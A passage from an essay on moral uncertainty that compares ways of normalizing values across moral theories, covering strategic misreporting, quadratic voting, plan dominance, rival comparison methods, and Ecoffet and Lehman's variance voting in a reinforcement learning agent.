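| MD | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119% |
| Range | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 120% |
| MADAM | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 138% |
| Mean-min | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 188% |
| Max-mean | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 188% |

Under range normalization, she always gains by raising options above her mean and lowering options below it, so she should give every option above her mean the maximum and every other option the minimum. This turns the method into approval voting, in which people only say yes or no to each candidate. MADAM fixes the options' total distance from the median, and each unit of distance counts equally toward that total, whichever option she uses it on. She should use all of it on the option whose true value is furthest from her mean, or on several if they are equally far. Under MD, the best report also has two levels,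 divided where the average values of the two groups are furthest apart.

This gives variance an advantage over MD, its closest rival. The advantage doesn't depend on comparing gains between theories, because each reporter measures her gain on her own scale. But it matters only where someone has a reason to misreport, so a person who privately weighs theories she understands well doesn't need it.

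The result also depends on the reporter's weight being small. A reporter with half the total weight can gain slightly by misreporting even if she knows nothing about the other person's values. Consider again two people with equal weight and three options. Reports with a standard deviation of 1 form a circle, and we can take her ignorance to mean that his report is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The two reports are arrows of equal length, so their total points halfway between them, always within the half-circle centred on her report. Each option wins in one third of the circle. She wants her half-circle to contain the whole of a's third and none of c's, and she achieves this by reporting 1, 0.5 and 0, however good b really is. If b's true value is 0.8, this raises her expected value from 0.912 to 0.933.

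### Knowing which options are close

The protection fails if a reporter knows that the decision is between two particular options. The other pairs no longer matter to her, so she should make the reported gap between those two as wide as possible, whatever her true values are.

Under variance normalization, a reporter who lies to gain the most influence over a choice between two options places them at equal distances above and below the mean and all the others at the mean. If there are n options and the gap between the two is g, the variance is g²/(2n), so a standard deviation of 1 allows a gap of √(2n), or 14.1 with 100 options. An honest reporter whose values are evenly spread over 100 options has a gap of only 3.4 between her best and worst. The liar therefore has about four times as much influence on this decision as the honest reporter could have on any decision. With 100 options, this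 ratio is about 17 under MD and 25 under MADAM. Under range normalization it is 1, whatever the number of options.

Variance is the best of these methods against a liar who knows nothing, and range is the best against one who knows which options are close. But range is also the easiest to rig by adding an extreme option, and Armstrong suspects that counting the worst outcome makes extortion possible.

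*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) studies a rule for dividing goods in which each person's reported values must add up to the same total and each good goes to whoever reports the highest value for it. A lie is safe if it can never leave the liar worse off and might leave her better off. With three or more goods, no lie is safe for someone who knows nothing about the other reports, because raising one value means lowering another, and she may lose a good she would have won. But knowing one other person's report can be enough to make a lie safe. Suppose she learns that someone has reported a higher value than hers for every good except g. She can't win any of those goods by reporting honestly, so she can safely assign her whole total to g.

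Leicht's fixed-sum variant uses the same kind of budget for moral theories. It does worse than variance normalization, even when its users are ignorant, if they care about expected gains and not just safety. In that case, the covariance formula implies that someone with a small weight should put all her points on her favourite option.

People who misreport often know something about the other reports. For example, members of a small committee have usually heard one another's views. Someone who writes down a theory's values after the rest of the calculation can adjust them until her preferred option wins. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) examines a similar problem in AI training, where a developer combines reward models that represent different groups' preferences. In experiments with the language model Llama 2 7B, groups could benefit by misreporting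 their preferences. The paper proposes a mechanism under which truthful reporting is each group's best strategy.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have studied lying under range normalization in particular. They call the method relative utilitarianism when it is applied to people's utilities, and Dhillon and Mertens defended it under that name.

Börgers and Choo's *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a planner and the people she plans for all have preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and she respects unanimity, then her utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Börgers and Choo ask when the planner's choices reveal how she trades one person's chance of getting their favourite alternative against another's. Under relative utilitarianism she trades them one for one,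 so moving a 1 per cent chance from Alice's worst alternative to her best counts exactly as much as doing the same for Bob.

Relative utilitarianism formally gives everyone the same stake, but people can still lie about the alternatives between their best and worst. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) analyses what happens when several people divide a stock of goods by this rule and all report strategically. They may report any utility function that rises with the amount of goods, but never at an increasing rate. The paper looks for Nash equilibria, sets of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own.

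In a market with equal incomes, everyone has the same amount to spend, and prices are set so that the bundles people choose use up exactly the goods available. Sobel found that any division this market could produce, given people's true preferences, is also the result of some Nash equilibrium of the reporting game. He also gave conditions under which no other results are possible in equilibrium, unless people choose their reports at random.

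Strategic reporting therefore doesn't have to end in chaos here. In a market with equal incomes, nobody prefers another person's bundle, because they could have bought it themselves. People still have a kind of equal say, but it comes from equal purchasing power rather than from adding up equally scaled utilities.

The choice of normalization may also matter less once people lie. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) showed that when two people can misreport their utilities, equal-income market outcomes are equilibria under several bargaining rules, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. These rules can lead to different results when people report honestly.

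This does not apply directly to moral theories. Sobel's participants divide goods, and each cares only about their own share, whereas moral theories all evaluate the same act, such as a lie the decision-maker tells.

### Quadratic vote budgets

Variance normalization is closely related to quadratic voting, a system in which x votes for or against an outcome cost x². Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, who proposed it, assumed that voters agree on the probability p that one more vote changes the result. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) report in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* that, under this assumption, only the quadratic price leads to the outcome with the highest total utility. Once a voter has x votes, buying slightly more costs about 2x per vote. She keeps buying until this price equals p times what is at stake for her, so her votes are proportional to her stakes.

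The original quadratic voting system uses money, which voters pay to one another. In *Quadratic voting with multiple alternatives*, Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2019) extended it to choices among several alternatives. They proved that as the group grows, each person's payment shrinks to zero and the probability of choosing the best alternative approaches one. Money gives voters a common unit, which moral theories lack.

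Georgescu and colleagues replace the money with a fixed budget of B credits per voter, which makes the link to variance clear. If v₁ to vₙ are a person's votes on n outcomes, the rule is

v₁² + … + vₙ² ≤ B

Adding the same number of votes to every outcome doesn't change the winner, so a voter wastes credits unless her votes average zero. The sum of her squared votes is then n times their variance. Unspent credits are worthless, so everyone has a reason to spend the whole budget, and all ballots end up with a variance of about B/n. Variance normalization likewise gives every theory the same variance. With a fixed budget of credits, however, someone who hardly cares votes as forcefully as everyone else, whereas if votes were bought with money, she could keep most of hers.

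The other normalizations correspond to other kinds of budget. If each vote uses one credit, the budget limits the sum of the absolute values of the votes, much as MADAM limits the total distance from the median, and an ignorant voter should put every credit on one outcome. A cap on the score for each outcome works like range normalization and leads voters to choose scores at the ends of the scale.

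A quadratic price can also arise without anyone choosing it. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman 2021) describes a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a group decision and charges participants tokens for the loss they impose on others. If the decision is already the best one for everyone else, a small move away from it causes them a loss proportional to the square of the distance. Braverman expects prices like this in voting, where decisions usually have far fewer dimensions than there are people, but not in problems such as allocating many separate items.

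A quadratic budget doesn't stop informed voters from lying. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a voter can sometimes gain by rating another outcome above her true favourite, which never helps in score voting. They are more worried about collusion. In one of their examples, one person casts 6, 5 and −4 votes on three outcomes, and another casts 10, 1 and −1. If the first switches to 7, 4 and −3 and the second to 9, 2 and −2, the totals stay the same, but the first uses 74 units of her budget instead of 77 and the second uses 89 instead of 102. They can then use what they save to cast more votes.

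Reporters can also gain influence by colluding under variance normalization. Suppose two reporters have uncorrelated values with a standard deviation of 1, and they agree to report the average of their values. The average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the method rescales it to 1. Together, their reports rank the options as before but have 41 per cent more influence. A group of k such reporters multiplies its influence by √k, so nine would triple theirs.

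Not knowing other people's values makes honesty the best strategy for a single reporter, but it doesn't prevent collusion, because colluders need to know only one another's values. Georgescu and colleagues' main remedy is a secret ballot, because people who cannot prove how they voted have trouble enforcing a deal. They also cite a proof by Weyl that a coalition has to be large relative to the electorate to spoil the result, which makes collusion mainly a problem for small groups.

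## Choices over time and rival ways to compare theories

A narrow normalization sets a new exchange rate between theories for each choice, so someone who makes many choices can get into trouble even if she reports every theory's values honestly. Sepielli noticed in 2013 that Lockhart's rule can lead a person to knowingly take a course of action that is worse than some alternative on every theory in which she has credence. Gustafsson developed a wider version of this point, which also counts against My Favourite Theory. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) had argued that this rule gives consistent advice over time, while its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary exchange rate or are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together leave a person worse off.

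### A plan that is worse on every theory

Suppose a person has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which, and thinks the two equally likely. The argument will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 0.6. The choice she then faces depends on what she learns:

| | Credence in T₁, T₂ | Value of "up" on T₁, T₂ | Value of "down" on T₁, T₂ |
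|---|---|---|---|
| The paper supports T₁ | 0.6, 0.4 | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| The paper supports T₂ | 0.4, 0.6 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the paper supports T₁, the values of the two options have a standard deviation of 0.5 on T₁ and 1.5 on T₂. Narrow variance normalization divides by these numbers, which makes the gap between up and down equal to 2 on both theories. Up then wins by 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 2. If the paper supports T₂, up wins by the same margin. Narrow range normalization, the Borda rule and My Favourite Theory also select up in both cases.

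Before she reads the paper, she can evaluate her plan as a whole. If T₁ is true, the probability that she will find an argument for it is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.6. According to T₁, going up in both cases therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down in both cases is worth 4. The figures for T₂ are the same. She can therefore be certain in advance that, whichever theory is true, her plan is worse in expectation than another she could have followed. This doesn't involve comparing the theories, because in each case 3.4 and 4 are on the same theory's scale.

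Gustafsson concludes that an adequate method must respect plan dominance: a person should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which she has credence. Keeping the chance of each piece of news at 0.5 even when she supposes that T₁ is true would not rescue the method, because the value of going up would fall to 3. Gustafsson also shows that MEC would violate a dominance principle calculated in this way, even when comparisons between theories are available.

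The stakes in this example oddly depend on what she learns about morality. Gustafsson removes this feature in a second version, where a random event unrelated to the paper decides which of two choices she faces. In one, going up is worth 7 on T₁ and 1 on T₂, and in the other these values are swapped. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. A narrow method recommends going up only when the newly favoured theory supports it. That plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

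### Committing to a plan

She could try to escape by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, a policy known as resolute choice. She has four plans:

| Plan | T₁ | T₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up in both cases | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up only if the paper supports T₁ | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Up only if the paper supports T₂ | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Down in both cases | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The standard deviation across plans is 0.67 under both theories, so variance normalization does not change their relative scale and picks the last plan. My Favourite Theory would pick one of the middle two.

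Gustafsson objects that resolute choice makes a person ignore new moral evidence and gives one moment special authority over all later ones. The first objection is convincing against a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory. If she has committed to the plan T₁ ranks highest and the paper supports T₂, she will still do what T₁ recommends. The objection is much weaker against variance normalization, because someone who uses it doesn't have to commit to a plan. She can compute the exchange rate once, over the whole tree of possible choices, and update her credences when she learns which theory the paper supports. If it supports T₁, up then scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, and down scores 4.

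The second objection still applies to this whole-tree method. Gustafsson argues that what she should do now can't depend on options that are no longer within reach. Suppose that, in the choice that follows a paper supporting T₂, up had been worth 14 on T₂ instead of 5. T₂'s standard deviation across the four plans would rise from 0.67 to 3.06. Normalization would then shrink T₂'s values so much that she should go up if the paper supports T₁, even though her options in that case are the same as before and she will never face the choice that changed.

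Broad normalization also avoids dominated plans, as long as its exchange rate stays the same. But Gustafsson says that if its weights are the agent's current credences about which options will come up, it is in effect a narrow method. If the weights come from her prior, he thinks it has the same fault as resolute choice.

He believes the problem is general. Without a comparison between theories, we know only that two theories disagree about the first choice and that one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to justify doing anything except following that one. The same is true of the second choice, and the two resulting choices together make up the dominated plan. So a method without such comparisons must either violate plan dominance or let unreachable options matter.

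### One exchange rate for both choices

The trouble disappears if she uses a single exchange rate. Let one unit on T₂ be worth k units on T₁.

- If the paper supports T₁, she should go up when 0.6 × 1 is greater than 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5.
- If the paper supports T₂, she should go up when 0.6 × k is greater than 0.4 × 3, so k must be above 2.

No value of k meets both conditions. When k is between 0.5 and 2, which includes equal units, under MEC she should go down both times. At more extreme rates she should go up once, which is better than always going down on one theory and worse on the other. The result holds in general because MEC with fixed rates maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' expected values, and a plan that scores lower than another on every theory also has a lower sum.

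The disagreement is therefore about what determines k. Gustafsson finds every known answer arbitrary. But he points out that even an arbitrary rate gives a person's choices a coherent structure if she keeps to it, and he suggests that MEC might still be the best approach. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, but grants that this is little help to someone who is uncertain.

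This concession weakens his case against broad normalization. If any fixed rate is acceptable, what a person should do today can depend on a rate she adopted in the past, which is the objection he raises to relying on a prior. Broad variance normalization at least gives a reason for its rate. The dominance argument is a stronger objection to narrow methods, which MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer, than to equalizing variance.

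### Comparing theories by their content

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for exchange rates in what theories have in common. He imagines Clara, who is sure that only consequences matter and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. On her first theory only pleasure counts. On her second, beauty counts too, and the theory includes a rate for trading one against the other. If both theories agree completely about the value of pleasure, a unit of pleasure can serve as the common unit. With credence p in the first theory, she should maximize

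pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

where a unit of beauty is the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure on the second theory. Suppose one option offers 10 units of pleasure, and another offers 6 of pleasure and 10 of beauty. The second is better if p is below 0.6.

Variance normalization would get this case wrong. If pleasure and beauty vary equally and independently across options, the second theory's values have a standard deviation 1.41 times as large as the first's. Equalizing the standard deviations makes a unit of pleasure worth 0.71 times as much on the second theory as on the first, although by assumption both theories value pleasure equally. Someone who knows why two theories assign the values they do should use that knowledge before turning to a statistic.

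Tarsney thinks shared content can also link theories that have no value in common. Hudson, a sceptic about comparison, described someone with credence 0.6 in the view that only pleasure is good and 0.4 in the view that only self-realization is. One act yields 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realization, and another yields 9 and 30. Hudson held that this person can't weigh the loss of 1 unit of pleasure against the gain of 28 units of self-realization, because she is certain that one of these goods is worthless. On Tarsney's approach, a little credence in a third theory that values both goods is enough to set an exchange rate between them. If, on that theory, a unit of self-realization is worth more than about a nineteenth of a unit of pleasure, she should choose the second act.

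This seems to rely heavily on the third theory. She may find that theory almost impossible to believe, yet it fixes the rate between the two views she takes seriously. If she gives some credence to several mixed theories, the method works only when they all imply the same rate, as Tarsney acknowledges.

Comparison by content doesn't always need numbers. Tarsney's second character, David, divides his credence between two absolutist theories. On both, an absolute prohibition applies whenever he is more than 50 per cent sure that an act would violate it. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people, but he doesn't know whether Thomas is a murderer or an innocent person who poses a threat by accident. Only the stricter theory forbids killing an innocent threat. Suppose David is 80 per cent sure that Thomas is innocent and 60 per cent sure of the stricter theory, and these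 doubts are independent. The probability that killing Thomas would violate a true prohibition is then 48 per cent, so David may kill him. If he followed the likelier theory, he would have to let the ten die.

The content of moral theories can also help with the ambiguity that makes prioritarianism hard to compare with utilitarianism. Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a similar view that gives double weight to the interests of people below a certain level of well-being. Tarsney says the reason for the doubling determines whether this view counts the badly off for more or the well off for less than utilitarianism does. The badly off count for more if the reason is that deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes, while the well off count for less if it is that people who already have enough can't reasonably demand equal concern from others. If the view gives no reason, he proposes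 a range, with a unit of benefit to a badly off person worth between one and two times as much on this view as on utilitarianism.

Even a range of rates can settle most choices. Suppose Simone gives each theory credence 0.5 and can help either a badly off person or a well-off one. She should help the badly off person if the well-off person would benefit less than 1.33 times as much, and the well-off person if they would benefit more than 1.5 times as much. The exact rate matters only when the benefit falls between those figures.

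Variance normalization could fill the gap here without contradicting the theories. If benefits to the two groups are uncorrelated across options, the rate it gives lies between one and two. If the benefits also vary equally, the rate is 1.26 and the dividing line is 1.39.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, extends the approach to the claims about the nature of morality that lie behind a theory's values, which can also prevent a comparison. If Clara thought that pleasure alone could matter only if moral facts are independent of people's attitudes, and that beauty could matter too only if they aren't, she would have no reason to think that pleasure is worth the same on both theories.

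Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared in this way a comparability class, and he admits that such classes may be few and small. He has no general method for comparing utilitarianism with Kantian ethics. He tentatively suggests that a person first weigh the theories within each class by their content, then use some other procedure between classes, such as following the class she finds most credible. Gustafsson's dominance argument applies to the procedure of following the most credible class whenever his two theories belong to different classes.

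Tarsney mentions variance normalization as another possibility for the second level, and it fits his view well. It would give rates between classes, and if those rates were broad, the dominance argument wouldn't apply. The classes would also help decide when to treat a family of theories as one and normalize its average. The result would still depend on the decision-maker's weights over options, but only for theories whose content gave no basis for comparing them.

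### Doing without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that people can maximize expected value without comparing moral theories, because they don't need to consider theories at all. They can assign credences directly to hypotheses about how choiceworthy an option is, much as someone can be unsure how heavy a parcel is without comparing rival theories of weight. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* defines an option's expected value as the sum of each number λ that might be its true choiceworthiness, multiplied by the person's credence that it is.

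Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this works once all the hypotheses use the same unit, but asks how a person could be justified in putting them in the same unit. In his example, a man is unsure whether he may eat fish because the moral philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer disagree. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one function for questions of this kind, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. He can now divide his credence between the two functions and set aside the theories behind them. But he still has no exchange rate between the functions and no reason to think they use the same unit, so he would not be justified in multiplying their values by his credences and adding them up.

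Aboodi describes another diner, Inti, for whom Carr's proposal does work. Inti is uncertain because her own intuitions conflict. She is inclined to think that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this inclination is a prejudice. She first assumes that it is correct and, on a scale where a morally neutral act is worth 0, gives eating the fish 1 and avoiding it −1. Then she assumes that it is mistaken and, using the same unit, gives eating −6. Avoiding the fish stays at −1 because her frustration is equally bad on both assumptions. With credence 0.5 in each, eating scores −2.5 and avoiding scores −1, so she avoids the fish.

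Inti can do this because she constructs both hypotheses herself, in the same unit. Aboodi adds that nothing would change if Inti thought of them as two moral theories. This casts doubt on the advantage Carr claimed for her proposal, because the proposal may work only where a person could have justified a direct comparison without it.

Whether the unit is available therefore depends on where the doubt comes from. It is hardest to find when someone defers to experts or disagrees with peers. Normalization looks most useful in those cases because it needs only each expert's numbers, but Aboodi rejects using it there as unjustifiably arbitrary. In Inti's case, a narrow normalization would discard information. She judges the gap between eating and avoiding to be 5 on one hypothesis and 2 on the other, but the normalization would make the two gaps equal, so the options would tie.

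Carr's approach and normalization both have difficulty with theories that only rank options. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests representing such theories by a range of numbers for each option, much as Chile's latitude runs from 17 to 56 degrees south. If a theory contains only a ranking, the range has no limits, and the resulting decision rules tend to forbid an option only when some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Variance normalization can't improve on this, because a bare ranking has no variance.

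### Building a scale from judgements

Inti found her unit in her own evaluations. The philosopher Stefan Riedener generalizes this idea, arguing that comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about what to do when uncertain between them, and don't exist independently of the people who are uncertain.

The mathematics comes from Harsanyi's theorem about planners, applied to theories instead of people. Suppose a person who is uncertain between theories judges which options are better overall, and her judgements meet the theorem's conditions. Her judgements must then match a weighted sum of the theories' values. Dividing each theory's weight by her credence in it gives the exchange rates.

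In practice, a few firm judgements might be enough to compare two theories. Suppose someone has equal credence in utilitarianism and a Kantian theory, and is sure that she should lie to save a life but should not lie to spare someone a headache. The wrongness of a lie on the Kantian theory must then be somewhere between the badness of a headache and that of a death on the utilitarian scale. If her credence in the Kantian theory later falls to 1 per cent, the expected badness of lying is at most a hundredth of that of a death, so she should certainly lie to save her family. It was very difficult to get that verdict from the statistical methods in Sophie's case.

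She reaches the verdict so easily because the overall judgements she started with largely determine it. Gustafsson reports a similar complaint from MacAskill, that people turn to a theory of moral uncertainty to learn which overall judgements to make, but this approach requires them to supply those judgements themselves. Gustafsson himself objects that many sets of judgements meet the formal conditions and lead to different choices, and he sees no reason to prefer one set to another.

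Unlike Tarsney's method, Riedener's can in principle compare any two theories with interval scales. But it needs firm overall judgements to start from, and normalization is useful when a person has none. MEC with a fixed broad normalization satisfies all of Riedener's formal conditions, so it picks out one of the many sets of judgements those conditions allow. The person could choose that set because the normalization gives each theory an equal say, and keep it until she reaches a firm verdict that conflicts with it.

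MacAskill has defended a more ambitious alternative, a universal scale of choiceworthiness. On this view, degrees of choiceworthiness are as real as amounts of electric charge, and all moral theories are about the same quantity. Gustafsson answers that the arbitrariness would then move into the credences. Two versions of utilitarianism could have the same structure, but one could have stakes ten times as high as the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either. If a person divides her credence evenly between them, they act together like a single theory with stakes 5.5 times those of the milder version. If she divides it nine to one in favour of the milder version, the figure is 1.9. She needs a basis for the split, which is as hard to find as a basis for an exchange rate between theories.

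### Desires in place of values

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces the comparison problem to an assumption that MEC shares with most of its rivals, which is that the numbers in the calculation must be the values that theories assign. Decision theory normally uses a person's own preferences. Makins therefore asks how much she would desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true, and calculates

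ED(A) = the sum over theories of P(T) × d(A given T)

P(T) is her credence in theory T, and d(A given T) is the strength of that desire. Makins argues that the desires are already on one scale because they all belong to one person.

One of his examples is a lottery winner who could give the money to a malaria charity or to her family. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial view that values these options at 1,000 and 10, and credence 0.6 in a family-centred view that values them at 40 and 60. MEC selects the charity by 424 to 40. But suppose that she would desire the two options at 70 and 40 if she were convinced of the impartial view, and at 20 and 80 if she were convinced of the family-centred view. Weighting these desires by her credences favours giving to her family, by 64 to 40.

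Makins believes this solves two more problems. It can handle theories that don't assign numerical values, because someone can suppose that the Ten Commandments are binding and ask how much she would then want to lie. It also keeps high-stakes theories from automatically outweighing the rest, since instrumental rationality, the pursuit of whatever ends one has, doesn't require anyone's desires to grow in proportion to a theory's values. If a person has extreme desires, one theory could still outweigh the rest, but Makins thinks it is then reasonable for those desires to guide her.

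Richard Bradley, who studies conditional attitudes, denies that we can compare the strength of desires held under different suppositions. Makins replies that people easily compare beliefs in this way. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. The reply is reasonable but limited, because probabilities all run from 0 to 1 and desires have no such fixed limits.

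A larger worry is that Makins changes the question. He asks what serves a person's ends, which may be partly selfish, and says openly that a choice can be rational in this sense and still deserve moral criticism. His approach gives less help to someone who cares only about doing right. She wants her desires under each supposition to match what is at stake. To know how strongly to desire keeping a promise if Kant was right, compared with saving a life if the utilitarians are, she needs the very thing she lacked, a way to compare the stakes across theories.

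Normalization could give her a rule for setting those desires. She might resolve to care about morality equally whichever theory turns out to be true, and measure equal care by equal variance. Instrumental rationality does not require her to do this, but the attitude is a recognizable one. It lets her use variance normalization without claiming that the theories themselves have equal stakes.

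## Variance voting in a reinforcement learning agent

The designer of an AI agent may also be unsure which moral theory is true, but the agent still needs a rule for every situation it meets. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman were the first to build variance normalization into such a rule. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, their 2021 machine-learning conference paper, uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which earns a numerical reward and may change the state. Over many attempts, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that collects as much reward as possible.

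Many researchers now try to make reinforcement learning agents moral by adding moral good and evil to the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call this approach sensible but complain that it is often unclear what standard makes the resulting behaviour moral. Uncertainty between moral theories adds another problem, because their values may not be in the same units. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it into one. On a utilitarian theory, each person harmed is worth −1. On a deontological theory that counts only harm the agent causes, diverting the trolley is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent adds up these values, weighted by credence, it should divert the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. Multiplying the deontological values by ten leaves that theory unchanged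 but raises the threshold to 0.71.

### From long-run values to votes

Philosophers usually apply variance normalization to complete options. A reinforcement learning agent takes much smaller steps, such as moving one square, and these matter morally because of what they lead to. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore define Qᵢ(s, a) as the expected total choiceworthiness, under theory i, of taking action a in state s and then following the agent's shared policy. A neural network learns this function for each theory.

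If k actions are available in each state, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over those actions, the variance for theory i is

σᵢ² = the average over states of (1/k) × the sum over actions of [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)]²

In each state the agent takes the action with the highest value of

the sum over theories of pᵢ × [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here pᵢ is the credence in theory i, and ε = 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions. The average covers the states that the agent encounters under its own policy, so the method is a broad normalization, but its weights come from the agent's behaviour rather than from a prior.

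Averaging over states preserves the difference between high and low stakes. Suppose each attempt consists of one trolley choice, and the number of people on the main track, X, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. The utilitarian gap between the two actions is X − 1, and the deontological gap is always 1. The table, an illustration rather than a result from the paper, gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent should divert the trolley.

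| X | Utilitarian gap | Threshold, normalizing each state separately | Threshold, averaging over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Normalizing each state separately is a narrow method, so saving nine extra people counts for no more than saving one. If all states share a single divisor, saving nine still counts nine times as much.

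Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from a quadratic vote budget, the kind that leads every voter to cast a ballot with the same variance. Each theory has one budget for a whole attempt, and its votes must be its Q-values, shifted and rescaled. As with any quadratic budget, centring the votes in each state on zero uses the least of it. Dividing by σᵢ then uses up the budget exactly, and most of it goes to the states where most is at stake. The derivation assumes a fixed sequence of states, which they admit is a strong simplification because the votes are supposed to influence what happens next.

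### Predicting a shared policy

Q-learning, the standard way to learn Q-values, assumes that the agent will later do whatever is best by the values it is learning. That assumption fails when several theories share control. Ecoffet and Lehman show this with a trolley problem in which the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to a guard who is protecting him. The lie itself doesn't matter under utilitarianism, but it is bad under deontology, though much less bad than the push.

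Q-learning overestimates the utilitarian value of lying because it calculates that value as if the agent will go on to push the man. The agent often lies to the guard and then, when deontology outweighs utilitarianism at the next step, doesn't push. Nobody is saved, so lying gains nothing on utilitarianism and loses something on deontology. This resembles the dominated plans that Gustafsson uses against narrow methods, but here the cause is a false prediction. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, Variance-SARSA, learns from the action the shared policy actually takes next, and it almost never produces the pointless lie.

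Another problem is that the policy determines which states the agent visits, those states determine the exchange rate between theories, and the exchange rate determines the policy. In one of the paper's examples, two theories have equal credence. At the first choice, going left is better by 100 on theory 2, and going right is better by 100 on theory 1. Going left leads to a second choice between options that differ by 4 on theory 1 and by 20 on theory 2. Going right leads to a second choice with these differences swapped between the theories.

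While the agent goes left, the average variance is 1,252 on theory 1 and 1,300 on theory 2. Theory 1 therefore has slightly more influence, and the agent should go right. Once it goes right, the two figures swap, and it should go left again. A policy that goes each way half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that might find such policies, but they didn't test it. In their experiments, the variances settled. A prior over options would avoid the cycle, because its weights wouldn't depend on what the agent does.

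### Nash voting

The paper compares variance voting with Nash voting, in which a separate network represents each theory. Each network has a fixed budget of votes for each attempt and learns to cast them for or against actions to maximize choiceworthiness according to its theory. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium that training is meant to reach.

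The agent has to multiply each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, rather than use the credence to set the theory's budget. Suppose casting x votes uses x² of a theory's budget, and the agent has credence 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism. If the credences were the budgets, deontology would have √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so utilitarianism would win. Splitting deontology into two versions with credence 0.2 each would give them 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes in total, which would reverse the decision even though both versions recommend the same action.

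In the simple trolley problem, Ecoffet and Lehman found that Nash voting ignores the stakes. Each network uses its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence wins whatever X is. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when each attempt contained two trolley problems and the networks had no information about how many people the second would involve, because it then made sense to save votes for a more serious case. Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single problem.

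A second experiment tested willingness to compromise. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it into two people, or do nothing:

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is not the best option on either theory when X is above 1, but it is close to the best on both when X is large. Nash voting almost never selected it. Variance voting selected it when the two credences were similar, and over a wider range of credences as X rose. In a calculation for one state with X = 5, the two theories have the same standard deviation, so their values need no rescaling, and diverting wins whenever credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

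Nash voting fails to produce a compromise partly because each network is trained against a fixed opponent. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without fixing which theory they would face, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley. Variance voting prevents strategic voting because the votes have to reflect the theory's values. This is easier to enforce in an artificial agent than among people, since the designer can compute the values directly.

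### The doomsday option

Nash voting did better than variance voting in one experiment. Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday action, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, to the simple trolley problem. The agent never takes this action, but under variance voting, adding it stopped the agent from diverting the trolley in many cases where it had done so before. Nash voting gave the same results with and without the doomsday action.

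The figures below show the effect when the formula is applied to a single state with X = 5. The paper averages over states instead.

| | Divert | Do nothing | Doomsday | Standard deviation without doomsday | Standard deviation with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 | 2 | 140.0 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 4.50 |

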